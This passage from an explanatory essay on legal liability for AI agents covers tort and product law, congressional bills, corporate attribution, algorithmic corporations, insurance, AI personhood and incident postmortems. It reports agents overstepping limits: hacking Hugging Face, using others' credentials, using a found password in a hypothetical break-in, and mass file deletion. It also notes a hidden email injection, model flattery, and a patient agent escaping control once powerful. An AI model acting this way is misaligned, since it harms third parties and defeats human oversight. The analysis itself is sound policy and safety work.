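1. If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
2. If the vendor doesn't comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective. It makes the same presumption if the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
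3. Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes the rest.

The vendor can try to rebut any of these presumptions. It can also argue that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states may restrict this defence.

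The directive also gives companies a reason to identify one another. A victim who can't find a responsible company within the EU can ask the distributor to name one. If the distributor doesn't do so within a month, it can become liable itself. This is a better way to find someone to sue than a number attached to the agent, because a company that stays silent may have to pay.

The directive leaves ordinary negligence claims to national law. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made those claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

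### Several defendants and one loss

Suppose the baker overcomes the obstacles in California and a jury finds all three companies negligent. It assigns 60% of the fault to the firm, 25% to the vendor and 15% to the laboratory. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full $60,000 from any of them. The company that pays can then seek the others' shares from them, which is called contribution. Under several liability, each company owes her only its own share.

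The difference matters when someone can't pay:

| | Firm finally pays | Vendor finally pays | Laboratory finally pays | Baker receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint liability, all solvent | $36,000 | $15,000 | $9,000 | $60,000 |
| Joint liability, vendor bankrupt | $48,000 | $0 | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| Several liability, vendor bankrupt | $36,000 | $0 | $9,000 | $45,000 |

The second row assumes that the firm and the laboratory divide the vendor's $15,000 in proportion to their fault. California applies joint liability to economic losses, such as the baker's lower sale price, and several liability to non-economic losses, such as distress. Other states apply the two kinds of liability differently. According to MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?*, some state proposals would make AI developers and deployers jointly liable, while others would protect companies that follow recognised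 practices for managing risk.

To get contribution from others, a company generally has to show that they were legally at fault too. If the rule on financial losses protects the laboratory, the company can't recover a share from it. The companies' contracts may also override the jury's percentages.

An agent identifier is probably more useful in this dispute than in any of the baker's own claims, since she needs only one solvent defendant. The companies need to know whether the wrong address came from the employee's instruction, the vendor's method for looking up contacts or the model's reading of the thread. They could find out from a log tied to one running copy of the agent. Better traceability may therefore change who finally pays without changing what the baker receives. It would benefit her directly under several liability, where she has to establish each company's share.

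### Hacking without intent

So far, the agent has made a mistake with a file it was allowed to use. Suppose instead that it couldn't locate the accounts, found a password in an old message and used it to enter the buyer's computer system. A human who knowingly did this would probably have committed a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law. But the Act's central offences require someone to act intentionally or knowingly. Nobody at the firm, the vendor or the laboratory meant the agent to break in, and the law doesn't recognise the agent as having intentions.

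The same difficulty arose when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The gap also affects civil claims, because a hacking victim can sue under the Act only over conduct that violates it.

Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, said that an agent might do something we would call a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), Weil argues that the law needs three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct.

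Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, agrees that the need to prove intent could limit hacking law, but he is more hopeful about civil courts. He told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that state tort law (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence) and the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair and deceptive practices could each provide a basis for accountability, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He praised the common law, which judges develop case by case, as flexible enough for new situations, but he still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

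Their positions are closer than they may look. If the firm had carelessly given its agent access to old passwords, the buyer could sue for negligence regardless of anyone's intent. Weil's warning is most convincing when everybody took reasonable care, or when the victim's loss is purely financial and the defendant is a stranger. Courts could also attribute intent to the program, as Ayres and Balkin suggest. That seems acceptable in a dispute over money, but imprisoning an executive for an intention that nobody had would be hard to justify.

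### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed three main ways to fill these gaps. The bills differ in whether the victim must prove carelessness and in how much they cover besides hacking.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to cover companies whose agents hack. According to the fullest account of the bill's tests, a Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Those who deploy an agent would be liable if they did so recklessly, according to Roll Call. Developers and deployers could face both civil and criminal liability, and Murphy has suggested that executives could go to jail.

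Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has drafted the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. According to Stanciuc, the bill would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would also make suing developers easier for third parties.

The older AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI systems nationwide. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists the claims against developers as defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and strict liability. Deployers could be liable for misuse or unauthorised modifications, but could ask the court to drop them from the case if the developer is available and solvent.

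| | Who would be liable | On what standard | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents that hack | Developers: no reasonable safeguards, when they knew or should have known of the danger. Operators: recklessness | Announced 29 September 2026; reported as introduced on 1 October |
| CLAIM Act | Developers of agents that cause harm | Liable even with reasonable care | Discussion draft, released 7 October 2026 |
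| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers in some cases | Product liability, partly strict and partly based on reasonable care | Introduced 29 September 2025 and sent to the Senate Judiciary Committee |

On 1 October, Roll Call still described the first bill as upcoming, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that the senators had introduced it. Trahan's proposal is at an earlier stage. It is a discussion draft, which members of Congress circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and members of the next one would have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

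The baker's leak wouldn't fall under the Hawley–Murphy bill, because nobody hacked anything. The CLAIM Act's standard would help her most, if its final wording covers financial losses and treats the vendor or the laboratory as the agent's developer. Under the AI LEAD Act, she would have to fit her claim into one of the product liability categories. She could probably keep her contract claim against the firm, because the Act would displace state law only where the two conflict, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

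The AI LEAD Act also deals with finding a defendant. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, a foreign developer would have to appoint a representative (an "agent" in the older, legal sense) in advance to receive legal papers, and the Attorney General would publish a register of these representatives. Victims could use the register to find a representative to sue through, but it would not identify each program that might harm them.

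### Existing law or strict liability for developers

The Trump administration would rather rely on existing law. As Stanciuc reports, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the surest route to safety is to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, think existing liability laws would work better than new rules.

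There is a reasonable case for relying on existing law. Victims can sue now, without waiting for Congress, and a judge can look at what a company actually did instead of whether it completed a checklist. Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has sued several AI providers, told Axios that consumer-protection and product-liability law can meet much of the need while governments debate. He has a financial interest in such lawsuits, but he also has experience bringing them.

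Bessent's slogan is stricter than the rule American courts generally apply. Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Creators would then be liable only if someone could prove that they were careless or that their product was defective. Eastland found few precedents on who is responsible for rogue agents or how careful companies must be. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, considers the gaps especially serious for model developers. Precedents may also be slow to develop because companies can settle the cases they expect to lose.

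On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the false tip to the Philadelphia police, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force warned that failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated", but it didn't specify the consequences. A company can't tell from such a warning how much an unsafe agent would cost it, and the warning doesn't compensate a victim.

Under strict liability, the baker wouldn't have to prove negligence. The Future of Life Institute argues that victims can't prove it when a few laboratories hold the evidence about design, training and safety. It compares advanced AI to blasting and storing explosives, for which the law already imposes strict liability because they remain dangerous even when people are careful. The comparison is more persuasive for an agent that helps to build a weapon than for one that sends an email to the wrong address, and the Institute proposes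 strict liability only for catastrophic harm.

One objection is that developers would be liable for choices they didn't make. The Fulcrum describes a federal policy framework under which developers wouldn't be responsible when a third party misuses their tools, and Congress would avoid open-ended liability that could produce excessive lawsuits. Senator Cynthia Lummis's proposed Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act would similarly leave doctors, lawyers and other professionals responsible for checking what AI tools produce. In return, PYMNTS reports, developers would have to publish their models' specifications. That arrangement makes more sense for a lawyer who reads a draft than for the accountants, whose agent sent the email before anyone could check it.

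Strict developer liability could also make deployers careless. If the laboratory always had to pay the baker's $60,000, the firm would have less reason to check new addresses, even though a check might take only seconds. The laboratory would then raise its prices, and careful firms would help to pay for careless ones. This is a good objection to making only developers pay, but it is weaker if the laboratory can recover part of the money from a careless firm, as contribution rules could allow.

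The objection is very weak when one company trains the model, sets the task and runs the agent, as OpenAI did in the Hugging Face incident. Under strict liability, that company wouldn't answer for anyone else's choices, and the victim wouldn't have to prove carelessness from records that the company holds.

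## Corporate liability, and proposals to make an agent a legal person

The accountancy firm that leaked the baker's file is a legal person, so she can sue it. A firm can't type an email or intend anything, so judges have had to decide whose acts, knowledge and faults count as its own. They spent most of the twentieth century on this and met several of the difficulties that AI agents now raise. Some scholars conclude that an agent should also be run through a kind of company. Others expect the agent's owner to use that company to avoid liability.

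### Whose acts count as the company's

In the early 1900s the New York Central railway officially charged 23 cents per hundred pounds to carry sugar from New York to Detroit, but secretly gave favoured shippers 5 cents back, a rebate banned by federal statute. A jury convicted the railway and its assistant traffic manager, Fred Pomeroy, and the court fined the railway $108,000 and Pomeroy $6,000. The railway objected that its fine would fall on innocent shareholders. The Supreme Court upheld the fine in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), reasoning that the railway had given Pomeroy authority over rates, so his use of that authority counted as the railway's own act.

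Prosecutors therefore didn't have to show that a company's directors were involved in a crime, and federal courts later applied the rule broadly. In 1972 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Hilton Hotels because a purchasing agent in Portland had threatened to stop buying from a supplier, although his managers had told him not to. A company can therefore be convicted even if it gave the right orders, but generally only if an employee committed the crime. If nobody at the accountancy firm meant its agent to hack the buyer's computers, there is no employee's guilty mind to attribute to the firm.

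British judges were more protective of companies. In *Tesco v. Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco supermarket had a poster offering a shilling off washing powder. The shop ran out of the reduced packs, an assistant put out full-price ones, and the manager didn't check. Tesco had a defence if the fault lay with "another person" and the company itself had taken reasonable care. The House of Lords held that the shop manager was another person, because only those at the top, who act as the company's "directing mind and will", count as the company.

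That is fairer to a careful firm, but it favours large ones, whose directors are far removed from daily operations. In 1987, 193 people died when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the manslaughter case against it failed because prosecutors couldn't prove gross negligence by any one person senior enough to count as its mind. Parliament has since widened the rule for economic crimes to include senior managers. Under the old test, nearly any business could avoid liability for what its AI agent did, since no director chooses which address an email goes to.

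A company can also divide its work so finely that no single employee knows enough to be guilty. A customer of the Bank of New England withdrew more than $10,000 in cash 31 times, always by handing a teller several cheques for smaller sums. The bank had to report cash withdrawals over $10,000 but didn't report these. Some employees knew about the withdrawals and others knew the rule. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew whatever its employees collectively knew. The bank was fined $1.24 million, and in 1987 an appeals court approved the judge's instruction.

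Pooled knowledge would matter a good deal in a case like the break-in at Hugging Face. Staff at OpenAI had noticed several warning signs in the weeks before it, and someone suing could argue that the company knew about all of them, even if no single employee did. But combining what employees knew doesn't create an intention that none of them had. In the Bank of New England case, the judges also relied on signs that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its duty. In 2010, another federal appeals court refused to use pooled knowledge to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims to the government.

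Fining the company may not change much if its managers treat fines as a business expense. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of the food chain Acme Markets, over rats in a company warehouse in Baltimore. Acme had 874 shops and about 36,000 employees, and Park said he had delegated sanitation to people he trusted. The Court held that he was guilty if his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct the problem and he failed to do so. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to act.

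Park's fine was $250, and the rule covers only certain laws that protect the public, such as those on food and medicines. It would suit AI agents in one way, because nobody would have to identify which of fifty copies did the harm before asking which executive could have stopped them all. The danger is that a company appoints a junior "head of agents" with no authority. The rule's defence of powerlessness would protect that person in court, but the press might still blame them.

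### How much the owners can lose

A finding against a company isn't worth much if the company has no money. Under limited liability, shareholders can usually lose only what they put in. Without it, few people would buy a share in a railway, since they could lose their homes after one bad crash. But it also leaves somebody else to bear any loss the company can't pay. A bank can protect itself by demanding a personal guarantee before it lends, but a pedestrian can't negotiate with a taxi company before one of its taxis hits him.

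In New York, a cab owned by Seon Cab Corporation injured John Walkovszky. The company owned two cabs and carried $10,000 of insurance on each, the legal minimum. William Carlton held shares in ten such companies, and Walkovszky claimed that they operated as one business, with shared finances, supplies, repairs, staff and garaging. He asked the court to "pierce the veil", meaning to ignore the company's separate existence and make its owner pay.

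In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), New York's highest court refused to hold Carlton personally liable for an injury caused by a cab belonging to one of his companies. It saw nothing wrong with splitting a fleet among companies, and thought the legislature should raise the insurance requirement if $10,000 was too little. Walkovszky would have to show that Carlton had run the business as his own and ignored the companies' separate existence. Judge Keating, dissenting, would have held Carlton liable because he had deliberately underfunded the companies while knowing that their cabs would injure people. Walkovszky then amended his complaint to allege that Carlton had run the business in his personal capacity, and the courts allowed that claim to proceed.

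Robert Thompson, an American law professor, counted how often such claims succeed in *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991). Courts pierced the veil in about 40% of roughly 1,600 decisions up to 1985. They did so in 42% of contract cases but only 31% of tort cases. One would expect the reverse if judges were protecting people who never chose to deal with the company. He found no case in which a court reached the shareholders of a publicly traded company. Peter Oh made a larger count in 2010 and found that tort victims did slightly better than contract creditors, so it is uncertain which group does better. Neither count includes claims that settled. On any of these figures, a victim who relies on piercing the veil takes a considerable risk.

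### The algorithmic corporation

Arbel and colleagues want to use the company form for AI agents anyway. AI systems would run their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which could hold money, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Humans would own it, and the public could find out who they were. Changes of ownership would take effect only once the owners had recorded them publicly, as with land.

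An ordinary company acts through people whom outsiders can identify, such as directors and managers, but an A-corp would act through a secret digital key. The owner would give the key to an AI manager, which could then spend the A-corp's money, sign contracts for it, and authorize other agents to do narrower things, such as buying supplies for up to $100. Anything an agent did under the A-corp's credentials would count as the A-corp's own act. The A-corp couldn't argue that an agent had exceeded its authority, because the agent would have no separate existence in law. As in New York Central, the company would be liable for what its agents did, but no one would have to find an employee like Pomeroy whose act could be attributed to it.

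If an A-corp causes harm, the victim sues it and can seize its assets. The owners would normally have limited liability, though they would still be liable for wrongs they ordered, and courts could pierce the corporate veil if they had underfunded the A-corp or mixed its funds with their own. Arbel and colleagues also say that someone who negligently created a harmful AI system couldn't use the A-corp as a defence. They favour limited liability because making an owner pay for harm that no owner could have prevented deters nobody, and because the protection would encourage people to register their agents. They add that they are "not dogmatists" and would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was needed.

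The disclosed owner supplies what the proposal calls thin identity. The more ambitious claim is that the A-corp would also produce thick identity, so that courts could punish a changing group of agents as one actor without knowing how many there were or what goals they had.

### Would it become one actor?

An agent with a goal needs resources, above all computing power. If agents can get resources only through A-corps, a court that takes an A-corp's money makes its agents' goals harder to reach. The weak point in this argument is the assumption that agents have no other source of resources. MJ Rathbun ran on an account that its operator paid for, and some of OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials. Arbel and colleagues reply that sellers of computing power would prefer a customer they can sue, so an agent outside the system would be "effectively unbanked". That is plausible for large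 cloud companies, but it doesn't cover a downloaded model running on somebody's own machine. Arbel and colleagues accept that governments would eventually have to make A-corps compulsory.

An AI manager has reason to limit the control it gives other agents, even copies of itself. Suppose one copy of Claude has the key and a task to book a flight to Istanbul, while a second copy has instructions to book one to Copenhagen. The first would be foolish to give the second full control. It might let the second compare taxi fares to the airport, and allow it to do more as it proves reliable. Human founders likewise give a co-founder access to the company's money and a stock clerk only routine tasks. The A-corp would thus come to pursue the manager's goals, with other agents doing limited work.

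Arbel and colleagues admit that a manager may not know its own goals, let alone another agent's. Even if a company's agents share a goal, the company may be careless in pursuing it. In the sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues, teams of agents with the same model and the same task usually worked less safely than one agent alone.

The paper relies on selection to handle cases where the manager chooses badly. An A-corp that gives its key to a rival agent will soon run out of money, as each side rushes to spend it. The A-corps that remain will tend to be well organised. But this process removes A-corps that waste money, which aren't necessarily the ones that hurt people. An A-corp that saves $10,000 a year by skipping safety checks may outcompete more careful ones for a long time. And even if an A-corp fails after an accident, the victim has already been harmed.

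The owner could also start again, or spread the risk over many A-corps from the beginning. Arbel and colleagues think registration fees and capital requirements would discourage this, and note that the telephone company AT&T hasn't split itself into millions of subsidiaries. Carlton's taxi business is the better comparison, because he divided a small fleet among ten companies to limit how much of his money a claimant could reach. Whether owners would be discouraged depends on how much capital each A-corp must hold, and the paper doesn't give a figure.

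The last step in the argument is that a coherent A-corp will take care because it could lose its assets. But if it responds to incentives, as Arbel and colleagues argue, it will also respond to the limit on what it can lose. An A-corp with $40,000 loses the same amount whether it causes $40,000 of damage or $1 million. It may have even less to lose because, as Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote, its owner might take all the assets as dividends and wind it up. Courts can sometimes reverse such payments if the owner made them to escape a debt, but the victim would have to win another lawsuit.

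A patient agent might also behave well until it was powerful enough not to need the A-corp. Arbel and colleagues answer that such an agent would gather resources even without an A-corp, but less visibly, and that other A-corps that profit from an orderly market would have reason to resist it. The first argument is stronger. The law professor Lynn LoPucki would instead ban algorithm-controlled companies, because he expects them to be useful mostly for crime.

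An A-corp could help or hurt the plumber. If the home-repairs directory ran Nora through one, he could look up the owner in minutes. But if the directory would already be liable for what Nora posts, putting Nora in a company with $2,000 might limit what he could recover to that amount. He would be better off only if he couldn't have found the directory without the A-corp.

### Forty thousand dollars and a million-dollar loss

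What a victim can recover may depend heavily on how much money the A-corp has. Suppose an A-corp holding $40,000 operates the sluice gates of a private fishing lake. One night it opens the wrong gate and floods a neighbour's plant nursery, which costs her $1 million. Assume that the A-corp is liable, and that she can't prove that its owner personally did anything wrong.

The owner could have installed an alarm that calls a person when the water rises. It costs $8,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 3% to 1%, which avoids an average loss of $20,000 a year (2% of $1 million). The alarm is therefore well worth buying for everyone taken together, but whether it is worth buying for the owner depends on the rule.

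| Rule | Neighbour receives | Owner's average yearly saving from the alarm | Worth $8,000 to the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited liability | $40,000 | $800 | No |
| Compulsory $1 million insurance, with a discount for the alarm | $1,000,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
| Compulsory $1 million insurance, with one price for everybody | $1,000,000 | $0 | No |
| Full owner liability, rich owner | $1,000,000 | $20,000 | Yes |
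| Full owner liability, owner with $200,000 outside the A-corp | $240,000 | $4,800 | No |

Under limited liability the neighbour recovers $40,000, or 4% of her loss, and bears the other $960,000. The owner has only $40,000 at stake, and 2% of that is $800. Full liability gives a rich owner the right incentive, but a poorer owner has less to lose and so less reason to spend.

Insurance pays the neighbour in full either way. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium is $30,000 a year without the alarm and $10,000 with it, so an owner who gets the discount will install it. If the insurer can't tell who has an alarm and charges everyone the same, the owner has even less reason to buy one than under limited liability, because the insurer also bears the $40,000. Insurers can partly restore the incentive by making the owner pay the first part of any loss.

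The rule also affects whether the owner runs the A-corp at all. Suppose it earns the owner $15,000 a year before any of these costs. With limited liability and no alarm, the owner loses an average of $1,200 a year to floods, so the business is profitable, but only because the neighbour bears flood risk without compensation. With insurance and the alarm, these costs come to $18,000 a year, and the owner would shut the business down.

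A legislature could require minimum capital instead. The alarm would pay for itself only if the A-corp held at least $400,000, since 2% of $400,000 is $8,000. With $400,000 in the company, the neighbour would still be $600,000 short, the money would sit unused in most years, and someone would have to stop the owner from withdrawing it. Compulsory insurance looks better on all three counts, if an insurer will sell it.

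That is doubtful at present. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that most agent risk falls under older policies, such as those for cyberattacks or professional mistakes, which weren't written with agents in mind and don't price that risk. Insurers have begun to exclude it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while in a separate survey only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The report's lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risk and several co-authors work for insurers, so they would gain from a larger market, but these findings reflect poorly on the industry.

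Past claims are a poor guide for setting premiums because agents change so quickly. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers test the agent itself, as security firms test a network by attacking it, and base the premium on the results. This would help with the discount in the flood case, since the insurer could charge less to an owner whose safeguards it had seen working. They think cover worth billions of dollars is possible by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards.

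The harder problem is that many agents can fail together. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. If one faulty update opened the gates at 500 lakes on the same night, and each flood cost $1 million, insurers would owe $500 million, and the 3% would not help them. For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a failure at the model's supplier. That is sensible for an insurer, but if a compulsory policy had this exclusion, the neighbour would receive nothing when the fault lay in the model. A government that made insurance compulsory would have to forbid the exclusion or cover those losses another way, perhaps through a fund that model developers finance.

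### The case against electronic persons

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating a separate legal status for robots, making the most sophisticated autonomous ones "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. Its resolution also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, neither of which requires the robot to be a person.

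Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant replied that year in *Of, for, and by the People*. They accepted that a legislature could make an AI system a legal person, because legal personality is a useful fiction and can include some rights without others. They thought this would be a mistake, because people could use electronic persons to shield themselves from liability, and the machines could violate others' rights with no effective way to hold the machines to account. One of their precedents was the International Tin Council, an intergovernmental body that supported the price of tin until it ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. English courts held that the Council was a separate legal person, so its creditors couldn't make the member governments pay. Those governments were easy to identify and able to pay, so the case is a problem for the view that disclosing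 an agent's owner is enough.

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in law, robotics, ethics and other fields sent an open letter to the European Commission. They said the European Parliament had overestimated what robots could do and that science fiction had distorted its view of them. They also argued that a robot with the legal status of a human might claim dignity, pay or citizenship. A robot with the status of a company would need humans to represent and direct it, and a trust would need a human trustee. The Commission didn't take up the idea of legal personality for robots, and by 2020 the Parliament itself was saying that AI systems have none.

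The letter's remark about capabilities is out of date, since agents now do days of skilled work without help, but its argument about the humans behind a company holds up better. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) develops that argument by noting that a corporation is a group of people, so someone can ultimately trace its decisions to them. Making an AI a legal person could let people hide behind "synthetic fronts", and the result might be "responsibility without retribution". The paper adds that agents can already trade and negotiate for people without being legal persons, which removes one commercial reason for giving them that status.

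An A-corp partly answers these objections. It always has a human owner, so nobody could set one up and disappear, as long as the ownership records were accurate. But the owner needn't direct it, and limited liability would shield the owner from claims, as Bryson, Diamantis and Grant feared. Compulsory insurance would make this much less of a risk for victims. The objection is therefore strongest against an electronic person with no money to pay damages, and much weaker if someone has to provide that money in advance.

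### Suing the ship

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, and rejects the idea that an AI system must be either a full person or a mere thing. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 to reconcile Māori and state ideas about its care, and nobody had to show that the river was conscious. An AI agent might likewise be subject to sanctions and able to make contracts without being able to vote.

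The paper's best example is a ship, which maritime law lets a claimant sue directly because its owner may be abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies. A court can have the ship arrested in port and, if no owner comes forward to settle the claim, order its sale and pay the claimant from the proceeds. The paper imagines an agent that earns enough to pay for its servers and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If the agent harmed someone, a court could seize its working capital or "arrest" its software.

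Arresting a ship works because a ship is valuable, has to come into port and can't be in two ports at once. An agent's software may be free to download, and arresting one copy needn't stop another. Seizing MJ Rathbun would have given Shambaugh only a text file of instructions for a program. But a court can freeze the ownerless agent's bank balance and use it to pay a victim. So this limited kind of personhood makes sense for an agent that has assets and no traceable owner. Where there is an owner, suing the agent alone would make it easy for the owner to avoid liability, and even maritime law usually lets the claimant pursue the shipowner as well.

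### American states that rule it out

Several American states have already decided against legal personhood for AI. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine state legislatures that had passed or considered laws against AI personhood, consciousness or moral status. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. In April 2026, Tennessee excluded AI, algorithms, software and any kind of machine from its statutory definition of "person", according to FastDemocracy.

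Some of these laws are mainly about nature. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids state bodies to recognise personhood in AI, along with plants, weather and astronomical objects. Other sponsors are concerned with liability. An Oklahoma bill would stop anyone from using AI to avoid accountability, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026). It passed the House 94 to 2, but HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) named a law on AI in schools as one of the state's few AI rules, and the sponsor was talking about bringing back his ideas in new versions. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel has proposed that nobody should be able to use AI as a shield from criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

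The Regulatory Review criticises these laws for having no expiry date and no way to take account of new science. It suggests that legislators should have to renew them after ten years. Until then, the laws would still prevent companies from blaming their software. Legislators who are mainly worried about liability would seem to give up little under this proposal, but it wouldn't satisfy the Ohio sponsor who said he was sure machines would never have inner experience because humans bear God's image.

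The bans might not stop the evasion they are aimed at. A business can put its agent in an ordinary limited company with little money, as Carlton did with his cabs, and no ban on AI personhood applies, because the legal person is the company. An A-corp might escape the bans for the same reason. This would be harder in Utah, since the Utah Code (2024) defines legal personhood to include the rights and duties of persons other than individuals, and a judge might see little difference between recognising a company that AI runs and recognising the AI. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) protects companies and other entities that the state recognised before July 2022, so it wouldn't cover an A-corp. Tennessee also has a statute that recognises organisations whose members govern them through software.

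The Ohio General Assembly's pending *H. B. No. 469* goes further. As introduced, it would bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's director or manager, which would rule out the A-corp. It would also let a victim hold the parent company or others in control liable by showing that they had deliberately underfunded an AI subsidiary to avoid paying damages, or had used the corporate structure to deflect liability. This is consistent with Judge Keating's view, although proving that someone underfunded a company on purpose is rarely easy.

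The bill is less clear about which human should pay. It places responsibility for harm on "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI", and it defines an owner to include anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates the system. In the plumber's case, that could mean the directory and perhaps also the agent builder, but it could equally mean the employee who typed the request to check some licences.

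## Incident postmortems and the search for causes

A court dividing the cost of an agent's mistake needs to know how the mistake happened, and so does anyone trying to prevent another. Airlines and software companies have long experience with prevention. After a serious failure, they or an outside body write a postmortem, a structured account of what happened, why, and what the organisation will change.

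### How investigators study a failure

Late on 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a code-hosting company, was trying to repair the standby copy of its main database. The engineer meant to empty a folder on the standby server but ran the command on the live one, and stopped it within a second or two. By then, only about 4.5 GB of roughly 300 GB remained.

GitLab published a postmortem with a detailed timeline, in which it repeatedly asked "why?" to trace the causes. Recovery was slow because the regular backups were missing. The backup program was the wrong version for the database and had been failing. Nobody noticed because the mail system rejected the warning emails, and nobody had tested the backups because no one was responsible for testing them. GitLab's planned repairs therefore included appointing an owner for the safety of the data, as well as technical fixes.

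Air accident investigators do much the same with more evidence, such as flight recorders, wreckage and maintenance records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes an aviation method that sorts causes into four levels: the unsafe act itself, the conditions that led to it, poor supervision, and the wider organisation. If a pilot landed too fast, investigators would also ask whether she was tired, who approved her hours, and whether the airline had cut its reserve crews. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) addresses each of its recommendations to a particular organisation and tracks the response.

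International aviation rules make prevention the only purpose of these investigations. The NTSB can't fine anyone or take away a pilot's licence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) handles penalties, and courts handle compensation. Many software companies try to do something similar with "blameless" postmortems. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, advises reviewers to assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. The advice is practical, because people who expect punishment will hide what they did.

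### From "human error" to "the agent did it"

During the Second World War, pilots of American B-17 bombers sometimes raised the wheels after landing when they meant to raise the flaps. The psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the two controls looked alike and sat side by side. He proposed putting a small wheel on one and a flap-shaped wedge on the other, so that pilots could tell them apart by touch. The pilots had made errors, but an investigator who stopped at that finding would have left the controls as they were. Sidney Dekker, who studies accidents, treats human error as a symptom of deeper trouble and tells investigators to ask why the action made sense to the person at the time.

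Postmortems should treat "the agent did it" the same way. Reprimanding an agent is pointless, so any lasting fix has to change its training, its instructions, its tools or the text it reads, or limit the damage it can do.

Investigators may be tempted to stop looking for causes too early when an agent apologises. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a Claude Code agent that deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds and then apologised. The apology is weak evidence about causes, because a language model can write a plausible one for almost any accident a user describes.

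The search for deeper causes can also go too far. If every cause has another behind it, each party can point to one that was someone else's responsibility, and the problem of many hands returns. Giving each repair an owner helps. A blameless review needn't excuse everything. Airlines that follow a "just culture" protect people who make honest mistakes but still punish recklessness and sabotage.

### What to look for when an agent fails

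In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan adapt these methods to AI agents. They sort possible causes into three groups and match each with the records an investigator would need.

| Type of cause | What it includes | Example | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, default instructions, scaffolding | An update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users | Default instructions, scaffolding logs, exact version, record of recent changes |
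| Contextual factors | The task, the tools, the information available | Hidden text in an email tells the agent to send out private files | The user's prompt, the pages and files the agent read, the tools' permissions and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | A coding agent overlooks part of a program and plans to build it again | The model's written reasoning, its outputs and actions, with times |

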